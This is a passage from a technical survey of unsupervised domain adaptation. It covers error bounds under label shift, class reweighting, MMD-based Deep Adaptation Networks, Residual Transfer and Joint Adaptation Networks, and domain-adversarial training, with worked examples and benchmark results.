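These examples depend on an unlucky choice of g. When the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, perfect matching causes errors whatever g is. Suppose half of the source pictures and 90% of the target pictures show mugs. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any head labels the same fraction of pictures as mugs in both. A head that is perfect on the source labels half of the target pictures as mugs, so it mislabels at least 40% of them. For any head, the source and target error rates add up to at least 40%.

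Zhao and colleagues proved a general version that also covers partial matching. Let J_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label proportions of the two domains, and J_Z the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If J_Y is at least as large as J_Z, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)².

The proof applies the triangle inequality to J_Y, the distance between the source and target label distributions, by going through the distributions of the classifier's predictions on each domain. The distance between labels and predictions is at most √ε_S on the source and √ε_T on the target, since a classifier with few errors predicts nearly the right proportions. The distance between the source and target predictions is at most J_Z, because predictions computed from the features can't differ more between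 domains than the features do. So J_Y ≤ J_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T, and rearranging and squaring gives the result.

In the mug example J_Y is about 0.38, so with perfect matching the total error is at least 0.07. This bound is much weaker than the 0.4 from simple counting. Matching can also fail when the bound is 0. In the one-dimensional example the bound is 0 because half of each domain has label 1, but the total error is 1.

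Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial network (DANN), Ganin and colleagues' method, to transfer between three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source training accuracy kept rising. We would expect this decline if further matching did harm, but the experiment didn't vary the proportions separately, so other causes are possible.

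### Matching class by class

One reply is to match the source mugs with the target mugs and the source staplers with the target staplers. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the required condition generalized label shift. For each class, the features must have the same distribution in both domains, but the classes can occur in any proportions. Under this condition they proved that every classifier on the features satisfies

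ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · (its error rate on the worst source class).

The ideal joint error no longer appears, and labelled source data are enough to estimate the right-hand side. In the one-dimensional example, the flipped version of g meets the condition, but the shifted version doesn't.

Unlabelled target data can't show whether the condition holds, so many methods use pseudo-labels, the network's own guesses. In the shifted version of the example, a head trained on the source assigns label 1 to every target feature above 1/2. The target features with guessed label 1 then exactly match the source features with label 1, and likewise for label 0, yet every guess is wrong. Class-by-class matching with pseudo-labels therefore needs guesses that are mostly right to begin with. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, explicitly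 accounts for the error rate of the guesses.

Recent work often compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels instead. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the 2010 bound to joint distributions, because matching inputs alone can fail when label proportions vary. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) covers domains that share only some of their classes, minimising an upper bound on the target error and progressively adding pseudo-labels. These bounds use the right quantity, but without target labels, part of the joint distribution must again be guessed.

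### Correcting for label proportions

A less demanding reply is to give each source example of class y the weight

w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y),

and match the target features to the weighted source features. In the mug example, source mugs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and other objects 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the two domains no longer differ in their proportions.

The weights depend on the unknown target proportions, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of each class right in the source. The fractions of all source examples are then 0.4 for mugs labelled as mugs and 0.1 for other objects labelled as mugs. If the classifier labels 74% of target pictures as mugs, the weights must satisfy

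0.4 w_mug + 0.1 w_other = 0.74
0.1 w_mug + 0.4 w_other = 0.26.

The solution is w_mug = 1.8 and w_other = 0.2, which are the correct weights. This method works if the equations have a unique solution and the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes within each class in both domains, which generalized label shift guarantees. The estimate therefore depends on generalized label shift, the condition that the matching is meant to achieve. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after every pass through the data, but the weights are not guaranteed to converge to the true values.

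The experiments used VisDA, which goes from synthetic to real images, and Office-Home, which has everyday objects in several visual styles. Unbalanced versions kept only 30% of the source images for half of the classes, to create larger differences in class proportions.

| Training | VisDA | VisDA, unbalanced | Office-Home, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
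| DANN | 61.9% | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 63.5% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| DANN with the true weights | 64.2% | 62.1% | 60.9% |

On VisDA, the benefit of ordinary matching shrank from 13.5 points to 3.8 when the source was unbalanced, and using the estimated weights recovered much of the loss. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because, for every method, Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

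A larger test, *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets with different amounts of label-proportion shift. It didn't use target labels to choose when to stop training. Many methods beat training on source data alone when the proportions were similar. Under the most severe shift, every popular method except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training. Some of the methods that failed, such as training on pseudo-labels, don't match features at all, so differing label proportions cause problems beyond those the lower bound covers.

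Garg and colleagues found that two corrections helped all the popular methods under severe shift. They resampled the data to balance the source classes and the target pseudo-classes, then adjusted the finished classifier to the estimated target proportions. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. The estimators assume that P(X|Y) stays the same, which wasn't true of these datasets, so their success is an empirical finding.

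The reweighted versions of DANN did worse here than in the 2020 experiments and often fell below source-only training under severe shift. The stopping rule can explain only part of this, since Garg and colleagues found that it made a difference of about 2 points on images. Their source-only networks were also stronger than those in earlier work, and so harder for every method to beat.

Reweighting corrects only differences in class proportions. In the one-dimensional example the proportions are already equal, so every weight is 1 and the shifted features are still matched to the wrong classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that weighted matching produces generalized label shift if the feature space divides into one region per class and the regions are the same in both domains. This condition also depends on target labels.

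### Later bounds

Zhao and colleagues also replaced λ with the average difference between the true labelling rules of the two domains. Their bound requires no assumption about the best classifier in H, and the new term is zero under covariate shift, when both domains share the same labelling rule. However, covariate shift has to hold for the features the network learns, and checking this still requires target labels.

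Johansson and colleagues argue that matching whole distributions is often unnecessary. A classifier can in principle learn the target task from a source that contains examples of everything in the target, even if the proportions differ. Their bound penalises differences in density only where the target is denser than the source and the source is very sparse, and it includes a term for information that the features discard. The bound assumes covariate shift in the inputs, and the term for discarded information can't be observed. Wu and colleagues also try to avoid requiring equal distributions, using relaxed matching.

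*Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on target error for classifiers that score many classes. The bound measures how far other classifiers can depart from the one being trained, instead of comparing all pairs of classifiers. It leads directly to an adversarial training method, but the maximum over other classifiers can still become meaningless when the set of classifiers is too large.

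Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained useful numbers by bounding the error of a single trained classifier h. They train a second, linear classifier h′, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. Apart from a sampling allowance, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + [ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)].

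Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated without target labels. The assumption is that h's disagreement with the true labels increases from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. This is plausible when a simple rule on the features predicts the labels in both domains.

Across 11 image datasets, the bound computed from the networks' class scores held in 99% of cases for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, but in only 75% for networks trained with them. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, because adversarial training makes the domains hard to tell apart, so a critic can hardly disagree with the classifier on one domain while agreeing with it on the other. When computed from the full features instead, the bound held in every case but was looser. The one-dimensional example breaks the assumption completely. Once the shifted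 features match, the bracket is zero for every critic, so the bound on target error is 0 even though the classifier gets every target example wrong.

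## Matching features in the task-specific layers with Deep Adaptation Networks

The Ben-David bound gives a reason to match source and target features but doesn't specify which layers to match. In 2015, Long and colleagues used the layer-freezing experiments to choose the layers. Their Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) is an AlexNet whose first layers stay fixed while its three fully connected layers are trained to produce similar features for both domains. It extends an earlier method that matched only one layer.

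### Matching one layer

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, inserted a new fully connected layer between fc7 and fc8 of AlexNet. Their method, DDC, trains the network to minimise

classification loss + λ · ‖mean source feature − mean target feature‖²,

where the features come from the new layer. The first term needs labels, so in unsupervised adaptation it uses only source images. The second term uses images from both domains. Here λ is the weight of the distance and has nothing to do with the ideal joint error, for which the bound uses the same letter.

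Tzeng and colleagues also used the distance, which requires no target labels, to decide where to put the new layer and how wide to make it. Between Amazon and webcam pictures, the distance was smallest at fc7 and largest at fc6, and a simple adaptation method was more accurate at layers with smaller distances. They then trained networks with new layers 64 to 4,096 units wide and kept the width with the smallest distance, 256. Another width did better on the test images, but 256 avoided the narrowest and widest layers, where accuracy suffered.

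This way of choosing is rough because the distance depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature doubles the distance between the means without making the domains any easier to tell apart. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features, and fc8 can undo the shrinking with larger weights.

DDC's penalty also misses any difference between distributions that have the same mean. If half the source features are −1, half are 1, and every target feature is 0, both means are 0 and so is the penalty, although the two distributions have no values in common.

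### How DAN divides AlexNet

DAN treats each group of layers according to what Yosinski and colleagues found when they froze it.

| Layers | Loss when frozen and transferred | Treatment in DAN |
|---|---|---|
| conv1–conv3 | None or slight | Frozen |
| conv4–conv5 | Larger, mostly from lost co-adaptation | Fine-tuned |
| fc6–fc7 | Mostly from specific features | Fine-tuned and matched |
| fc8 | Cannot transfer to new classes | New, trained from random weights, and matched |

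Freezing conv1 to conv3 also limits overfitting, which matters because Office-31 has only 4,652 images. Fine-tuning alone is not enough for the fully connected layers, because the only labels come from the source and training on them would fit these layers even more closely to the source.

The freezing results support this division less directly than the table suggests, because they come from new classes within one domain. In the radar experiments of Huang and colleagues, a change of domain seemed to matter from the second layer on. The co-adaptation argument is also weaker here, because Yosinski and colleagues saw accuracy drop from broken co-adaptation when the layers above the cut restarted from random weights, whereas DAN's conv4 to fc7 start from pretrained weights that already fit conv1 to conv3.

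Long and colleagues left matching the convolutional layers to future work, along with finding a principled way to locate the boundary between general and specific layers.

The full training objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ J(θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ d²(Sₗ, Tₗ), with the second sum over layers l = 6, 7, 8,

where J is the usual classification loss on the n labelled images, θ(xᵢ) is the network's prediction, and d²(Sₗ, Tₗ) is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the source and target features of layer l.

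### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference between a function's average on one distribution and its average on the other, over a chosen class of functions. The divergence in the Ben-David bound has a similar form, but its maximum is over classifiers, which jump between 0 and 1, whereas MMD uses smooth functions.

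A kernel k(x, y), which scores how similar two points are, determines the class of functions. The maximum then has an exact formula:

MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t),

where s and s′ are independent draws from the source, t and t′ are independent draws from the target, and E is the average over all draws. It is the average similarity within the source plus that within the target, minus twice the similarity across the two. If the kernel is the ordinary product of two feature vectors, the formula reduces to DDC's squared distance between means.

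DAN uses Gaussian kernels,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ),

which equal 1 for identical points and approach 0 as the points move apart. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the earlier case, with source features of −1 and 1 and target features of 0, a kernel with γ = 4 gives an MMD² of about 0.13.

The bandwidth γ decides which distances count as close. A common choice, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between the training points. Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out in *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests* that nothing guarantees this is a good value. It fails when two distributions differ only in fine details much smaller than their overall spread. It can also work badly with small samples, especially when the points have many dimensions (according to the 2016 review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*),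 as AlexNet's 4,096-dimensional fc6 and fc7 features do.

A badly chosen bandwidth also weakens training. A Gaussian kernel pulls two points at distance r together with strength (2r/γ)·exp(−r²/γ). With γ = 4, the pull is 0.39 at distance 1 but less than one billionth at distance 10, so training would hardly move a source and a target image that started that far apart. With γ = 1024, the pull at distance 10 is still 0.018.

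### Mixing kernels

Long and colleagues avoided picking a single bandwidth. They started from the median value γ and used bandwidths from γ/256 to 256γ, each √2 times the one before, which makes 33 kernels. The combined kernel is

k = Σᵤ βᵤ kᵤ, with βᵤ ≥ 0 and Σᵤ βᵤ = 1.

To choose the weights β, they used a criterion from statistical testing. A two-sample test decides whether two samples come from the same distribution, and it can fail by missing a real difference. Gretton and colleagues showed that, for large samples, a test based on the cheap estimate of MMD described below misses a real difference with probability

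Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − √n · d² / (σ√2)).

Here a is the accepted rate of false alarms, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of samples from each side, and σ is the standard deviation of the individual terms in the estimate. The best kernel therefore has the largest d²/σ, the ratio of the estimated difference to its noise.

Mixing kernels can raise this ratio above that of any single kernel. Suppose two kernels with uncorrelated noise each give d² = 0.2 and σ = 1, for a ratio of 0.2. With half the weight on each, d² is still 0.2, but σ falls to 0.71 and the ratio rises to 0.28. Gretton and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation where two distributions differed in two coordinates. A test using a weighted mixture of kernels missed the difference much less often than one using the best single kernel, though the advantage shrank as they added irrelevant coordinates.

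The kernel weights β are found by solving a small quadratic programme. If d is the vector of MMD² values for the individual kernels and Q is the covariance matrix of their terms, the solution minimises βᵀ(Q + εI)β subject to dᵀβ = 1 and β ≥ 0, with ε = 0.001 to keep the problem stable. DAN alternates between updating the network's weights to reduce the measured difference between the domains and updating β to make the remaining difference as detectable as possible.

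The statistical guarantee does not carry over to DAN, because Gretton and colleagues choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on another, while DAN uses the same images for both. A kernel that is good at detecting differences also may not help a network classify target images. Long and colleagues compared their mixture with a single kernel but not with 33 equally weighted ones, so their results don't establish whether the learned weights matter or only the range of bandwidths.

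### Estimating the distance from four images

Averaging over every pair among n images takes on the order of n² comparisons. DAN uses an estimate from Gretton and colleagues whose cost grows only in proportion to n. It takes images in groups of four, two from the source (s₁, s₂) and two from the target (t₁, t₂), and computes

g = k(s₁, s₂) + k(t₁, t₂) − k(s₁, t₂) − k(s₂, t₁).

The average of g over all the groups estimates MMD². Each group is independent of the others, which suits training on small batches.

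Take the kernel exp(−r²/4), where r is the distance between two points, with source features 0 and 1 and target features 2 and 3. Both within-domain pairs are 1 apart, so each has a similarity of 0.779. The cross pairs are 0 with 3, which gives 0.105, and 1 with 2, which gives 0.779. Hence

g = 0.779 + 0.779 − 0.105 − 0.779 ≈ 0.67.

If the target features are 0 and 1, like the source, all four similarities are 0.779 and g = 0.

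A single group gives a noisy estimate that depends even on the order of the images. Listing the first target as 3 and 2 gives 0.82 instead of 0.67. Listing the second target as 1 and 0 gives −0.44, although the true MMD² is never negative. Averaging over many groups reduces the noise, but the estimate remains less precise than one that uses every pair.

Gretton and colleagues recommend the faster estimate, which uses groups of four, when data are unlimited and time is short, and the full estimate, which uses all pairs, when data are limited. Office-31 is closer to the second case, since its largest domain has 2,817 images. In *B-tests*, Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko (2013) compare all pairs within blocks of images and average over the blocks. This detects differences better than groups of four and takes less computation than using all pairs.

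Long and colleagues had another reason for their choice. They attributed part of DDC's lower accuracy to the biased estimate it gets from computing the distance within each small batch. But this bias comes from comparing each image with itself, and leaving out those comparisons removes it while keeping the other pairs.

### One matched layer or several

The table shows the accuracy Long and colleagues reported on Office-31, with AlexNet throughout. The average covers all six transfers among the three domains.

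| Method | Matched layers | Kernels | Amazon to webcam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the source only | None | None | 61.6% | 70.1% |
| DDC | One new layer after fc7 | One | 61.8% | 70.6% |
| DAN, fc7 only | fc7 | Many | 63.2% | 71.1% |
| DAN, fc8 only | fc8 | Many | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| DAN, single kernel | fc6–fc8 | One | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| Full DAN | fc6–fc8 | Many | 68.5% | 72.9% |

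These figures are dated, since adapted ResNet-50 networks now average about 92% on the same benchmark, but they show how little DDC added to fine-tuning. In their paper, Tzeng and colleagues had compared DDC with a classifier on frozen AlexNet features. On the Amazon-to-webcam transfer, that classifier reached 52.2% and DDC reached 59.4%. Most of that gap probably came from fine-tuning.

Full DAN gained 2.8 points on average over fine-tuning. The gain was 6.9 points from Amazon to webcam and about 3 points on each of the other three hard transfers. The plain network was already above 95% on transfers between the webcam and the SLR camera, which left little room for improvement.

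The evidence for matching several layers is weaker than the evidence for matching at all. With many kernels, matching all three layers instead of fc8 alone raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but the gain was 4.7 points from Amazon to webcam and only about 1 point on average over the other five transfers. On six further transfers involving the Caltech-256 collection, accuracy was 84.0% with fine-tuning, 86.4% with matching at fc8 alone, and 87.3% with full DAN.

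The two improvements also reinforced each other, and nobody has explained why the effect was so large. From Amazon to webcam, matching more layers with one kernel beat DDC by 1.5 points and using more kernels on one layer beat it by 1.4 to 2.0, but doing both beat it by 6.7. DDC is an imperfect baseline because it also adds a layer. Long and colleagues didn't test fc6 alone or any pair of layers, so their results don't show which layers the gain depends on.

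Results also varied between runs. A year later the same group reported 68.8% for fine-tuning and 71.7% for DAN on the same six transfers. DAN still led by 2.9 points, but the plain network's accuracy from SLR to Amazon had dropped from 51.1% to 45.5%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the partial versions of DAN are therefore too small to rank them. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that adaptation methods in general differed less than earlier work had suggested.

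In theory, matching the fc6 features is enough. The fc7 and fc8 outputs are computed from fc6 with the same weights for both domains, so if the fc6 features had the same distribution in both domains, the fc7 and fc8 features would too. Matching fc8 alone would still allow the fc6 features to differ. Adding penalties at fc7 and fc8 can help only because matching at fc6 is incomplete in practice. These penalties reduce the differences that remain in the later layers, which affect the predictions more directly.

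Later systems match either one layer, as DDC does, or several, as DAN does. *Efficient unsupervised domain adaptation via self-supervised vision transformer and synergistic cross-domain alignment* (2024) resembles DDC, with a few fully connected layers on top of DINOv2 and one MMD penalty on their output. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026), which concerns models that plan driving routes from images and text, also matches several layers. It chooses them by a diagnostic test on the domains in question, whereas DAN took its assumption about which layers are task-specific from earlier work. The method applies MMD only where the test shows that the shift is mainly in the image features, and it trains small add-on matrices in the attention parts of those layers instead of all their weights.

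### How strongly to match

Long and colleagues varied λ between 0.1 and 2 on two transfers to the webcam, one from Amazon and one from Caltech-256. Accuracy first rose with λ and then fell. Tzeng and colleagues, who chose λ = 0.25 for DDC, had explained that the penalty has no effect if λ is too small, and that the network gives all images nearly the same features if λ is too large.

If DAN collapses completely and gives every image the same features, its MMD penalty is zero, but it has to guess among 31 classes, so its classification loss is about ln 31 ≈ 3.4. With Gaussian kernels, each MMD² is at most 2, so the three penalties add up to at most 6λ. Collapse can therefore give a lower total loss only if λ is above roughly 0.57. Accuracy can fall at much smaller values of λ, because the penalty can also match target images with source images of the wrong class.

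When the target data has no labels, λ can't be chosen by target accuracy. Long and colleagues instead used the classifier's error on held-out source images and the error of a second classifier trained to distinguish the two domains, neither of which requires target labels. A good λ keeps the first error low and the second high. The one-dimensional example in which every target label was wrong would pass this check perfectly, so the check can find a λ that matches the domains but can't show whether they are matched correctly.

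### Domains that stay easy to tell apart

DAN reduces the difference between the source and target domains but does not remove it. Long and colleagues measured this difference with the proxy A-distance, which is larger when a classifier can more easily tell source features from target features. They used a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on the transfers from Amazon and from Caltech-256 to the webcam. The distance was larger for the plain network's deep features than for raw features. DAN reduced it, but it was still larger than for raw features.

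Long and colleagues called this surprising, but Tommasi and colleagues had already found that AlexNet features make datasets easier to identify. The divergence term of the bound is therefore larger for DAN's features than for the raw ones, yet DAN classifies the target data far better. The other terms must account for the improvement, since a classifier can do much better on both domains with deep features.

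MMD can also be small when the A-distance is large. Suppose every source feature is 0 and every target feature is 0.1. With the kernel exp(−r²/4), MMD² is about 0.005, so the penalty is almost zero. But a classifier with its threshold at 0.05 still separates the domains perfectly, and the A-distance is 2, its largest possible value. This shift would hardly affect a head whose decision boundaries are far from these values. A large A-distance after adaptation therefore doesn't show that the remaining difference is harmful.

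### What DAN's bound assumes

Long and colleagues supported DAN with a bound of their own,

ε_T ≤ ε_S + 2d + C,

where ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, d is the MMD between the domains, and C covers the complexity of the set of classifiers and the error of the best joint classifier. The bound makes training look safe, since DAN reduces the first two terms and C is a constant.

However, as with all feature matching, C is constant only while the features are fixed, and DAN trains them. *Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019), which Long co-wrote four years after DAN, warns that adversarial feature matching can increase the error of the best joint classifier.

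The proof has another weakness. It starts with the divergence between the domains, which can't exceed 2, and then replaces it with 2(1 + d) plus a sampling allowance. This replacement holds for any two distributions because 2(1 + d) is never below 2. The constant 2 is then absorbed into C, so C is at least 2 and the bound allows a target error above 200% even when d is 0. The formula therefore doesn't limit the target error, though it does indicate a direction for training.

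Long and colleagues also argued that matching fc8 along with the feature layers addresses differences between domains in how features relate to labels. But fc8 outputs the network's predicted class probabilities, not the true labels, so matching it makes the predicted class proportions similar in both domains. That can be harmful when the true proportions differ, as in the earlier example with mugs. The survey *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of MMD methods and reports that class-weighted versions do better.

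### Residual Transfer Networks

DAN uses one head for both domains, on the assumption that matched features make the source classifier right for the target as well. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks*, dropped this assumption. Their network (RTN) has a target head f_T and a source head f_S, related by

f_S(x) = f_T(x) + Δf(f_T(x)),

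where Δf is a pair of small fully connected layers that take the target head's class scores as input. Source labels train f_S, and through the sum they also train f_T. The design follows that of a ResNet, in which a block only has to learn a small correction to its input.

RTN has no target labels to show how the two heads should differ, so it adds a penalty on the entropy of the target predictions, −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With two classes, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69 and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, so the penalty favors confident predictions. This moves the boundaries between classes into regions with few target images. The penalty helps if each class forms its own cluster, but a network can also lower it by making wrong predictions with high confidence.

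Without the entropy penalty, Δf shrank to nearly zero and the two heads became almost identical. RTN therefore relies on the assumption that classes form clusters to learn different heads from unlabelled images. If the target labels were permuted, as in CIFAR-Flip, RTN could not detect the change.

RTN also matches features differently. It multiplies each output of a new narrow layer by each output of the classifier layer and applies a single MMD penalty to the products. The table shows how much each addition contributed to average accuracy on Office-31 and on 12 transfers among the Office-31 domains and Caltech-256, using the ten classes the two datasets share.

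| Method | Office-31 | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the source only | 68.8% | 86.1% |
| DAN | 71.7% | 90.1% |
| RTN, matching only | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| RTN, matching and entropy | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| RTN, with separate heads as well | 73.7% | 93.4% |

The separate heads added 0.8 points in both cases. On Office-Caltech the entropy penalty, which doesn't depend on separate heads, added more than three times as much. The journal version of DAN, *Transferable Representation Learning with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2018), later also adopted the idea of placing boundaries where target images are sparse.

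Long and colleagues trained one classifier on labelled Amazon pictures and another on labelled webcam pictures, and took the substantial difference in their weights as evidence that the domains need different classifiers. This evidence is weak because two classifiers can have quite different weights and still label most images alike. Long and colleagues also chose the penalty weights on the transfer from Amazon to webcam, using one labelled webcam picture per class, so RTN's results on that transfer, where it gained most, were not entirely unsupervised.

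### Joint Adaptation Networks

DAN's three penalties treat the layers separately, so a source image and a target image can pull together at fc7 even when the network assigns them to different classes at fc8. Joint Adaptation Networks (JAN), which Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, use one penalty on the joint distribution of all the matched layers. The formula for MMD stays the same, but the similarity of two images is now the product of their similarities at each layer:

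k(x, y) = k₆(x, y) · k₇(x, y) · k₈(x, y).

Suppose a Webcam image of a stapler has a similarity of 0.9 to an Amazon image of a mug at fc7 and of 0.1 at fc8. Ignoring fc6, their joint similarity is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the pull between them at fc7 is a tenth of what a separate penalty would exert. JAN therefore mostly brings together images that the network already classifies alike. Like class-by-class matching with pseudo-labels, it pulls an image towards the wrong class when the prediction at fc8 is wrong.

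Long and colleagues described the joint distribution of the layers as a stand-in for the joint distribution of images and labels, which DAN leaves out. But because fc7 and fc8 are functions of fc6, a perfect match at fc6 would also make the joint penalty zero, whatever the true labels were. JAN changes the order in which partial matching removes the differences between domains. Long and colleagues also measured the joint distance between fc7 features and the true labels of both domains; the network had not used the target labels in training. This distance was much smaller for JAN than for DAN or the plain network, so on these data the matching mostly paired the right classes. JAN's A-distance was also much smaller than DAN's.

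JAN and RTN also fine-tune all the convolutional layers instead of freezing conv1 to conv3 as DAN does, and they use one Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth instead of DAN's learned mixture. JAN increases the weight of its penalty during training because the features are noisy at first. The weight is 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1, where p is the completed fraction of training, so it rises from 0 to about 0.99 by the halfway point.

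| Average on Office-31 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the source only | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| DDC | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| DAN | 72.9% | 80.4% |
| RTN | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| JAN | 76.0% | 84.3% |

Matching helped ResNet-50 more than AlexNet, so it was still useful with a better pretrained network. For JAN on ResNet-50, Long and colleagues matched only the last feature layer and the classifier. Switching to the better network still helped more than any of these methods, since plain ResNet-50 slightly outperformed JAN on AlexNet. The AlexNet figures for DAN and RTN come from earlier papers with different training schedules and baselines, so JAN's 3.1-point lead over DAN is not due to joint matching alone.

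Another benchmark, ImageCLEF-DA, has three domains, each with 50 images from each of the same 12 classes, so class proportions do not differ between domains. With ResNet-50, DAN raised average accuracy over six transfers from 80.7% to 82.5%, but it did worse than plain fine-tuning on three of them. Accuracy rose by a total of 12.0 points on the two transfers from Caltech-256 and fell by a net 2.1 points on the other four. Matching each layer separately can therefore reduce accuracy even when class proportions are equal. JAN averaged 85.8% and beat plain fine-tuning on all six transfers.

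## Adversarial and covariance matching, and how they fare in controlled comparisons

DAN measures the difference between source and target features with MMD, which is a fixed formula apart from its kernel weights. Domain-adversarial training uses a classifier that learns to tell the domains apart while the network trains. Deep CORAL compares only the covariances of the features. Domain-adversarial training and Deep CORAL both beat plain fine-tuning when they were new, but their advantage shrank in later studies that tuned plain training as carefully as matching.

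### Domain-adversarial training

The domain-adversarial network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues has three parts. The feature layers, with weights θ_f, turn an image into features. A head, with weights θ_y, predicts the class from them. A domain classifier, with weights θ_d, reads the same features and predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. The objective is

E = L_class − λ (L_source + L_target),

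where L_class is the average classification loss on the labelled source images, and L_source and L_target are the domain classifier's average losses on the two domains. Training changes θ_f and θ_y to make E smaller and θ_d to make it larger. Because the domain losses have a minus sign, the domain classifier gets better at telling the domains apart while the feature layers make this harder.

The domain classifier's error is the e in the proxy A-distance, so DANN lowers an estimate of the divergence in the Ben-David bound. DANN does not control the ideal joint error, so even perfect matching can pair the wrong classes. Ganin and colleagues add that the bound needs a domain classifier at least as flexible as the head; theirs had two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

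Ordinary gradient descent moves all weights downhill on one loss, but θ_f and θ_d need opposite directions on the domain loss. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features through unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. One training step then goes as follows:

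1. The network computes features for 128 images, half from each domain.
2. The head computes the classification loss on the 64 source images, and the domain classifier computes the domain loss on all 128.
3. Both gradients flow backwards. The domain gradient changes sign when it leaves the domain classifier and enters the feature layers.
4. All three parts update their weights at once.

Suppose an image has one feature, f, and the domain classifier gives it probability 1/(1 + exp(−2f)) of coming from the target domain. A target image with f = 1 gets a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of its domain loss with respect to f is −0.24. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary gradient descent would move f to 1.12, making the image easier to recognise as a target image. The reversed gradient (with λ = 1) moves f to 0.88 instead. It also moves a source image from f = −1 to −0.88, so the domains get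 closer. The target image's gradient also raises the domain classifier's weight from 2 to 2.06, which makes the classifier separate the two domains more sharply.

If the target image starts at f = 5, the gradient is only about 0.00009, because the domain classifier is already almost certain. A very large initial difference between domains can therefore stall training. Ganin and colleagues point to a remedy from generative adversarial networks, in which the gradient of another loss replaces this part of the gradient. They also raised λ from 0 to nearly 1 during training, using the schedule that JAN later adopted, so that early, noisy domain predictions had little effect on the features.

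| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits to MNIST-M (the digits blended into photographs) | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN raised AlexNet's accuracy on Office-31 from 64.2% to 73.0% when transferring from Amazon to webcam images. It did no better than the unadapted network, which reached 25%, when transferring from MNIST to house numbers. MNIST digits vary much less than house numbers, and the features of a network trained on MNIST strongly separated the two domains.

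### Where the domain classifier attaches

With AlexNet, Ganin and colleagues attached the domain classifier to a 256-unit layer after fc7, where DDC also applies its penalty. In their smaller networks, they attached it to the output of the convolutional layers. The reversed gradient reaches only the layers below the attachment point. Attaching the classifier early leaves few layers to do the matching, though a perfect match there would carry through to every layer above. Attaching it later lets more layers adjust, but the classifier receives only the information those layers have kept.

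Musgrave and colleagues compared applying the matching loss to the final class probabilities with applying it to an earlier layer. The earlier layer was either the output of the pretrained network or the last hidden layer above it, whichever tuned better, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. They used a small network for the digits and ResNet-50 for Office-31 and Office-Home. From MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN reached 93.8% accuracy with the earlier layer and only 69.1% with the class probabilities. On Office-31 the two were nearly equal (86.7% and 86.5%), and on Office-Home the class probabilities were better, by 67.2% to 65.7%. A plausible explanation is that matching class probabilities works only when most predictions are already right.

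In *Impact of ImageNet Model Selection on Domain Adaptation*, Zhang and Davison fed features from frozen pretrained networks to twelve methods. Features from the layer just before the last fully connected one worked best on all three of their benchmarks.

### Class-conditional versions

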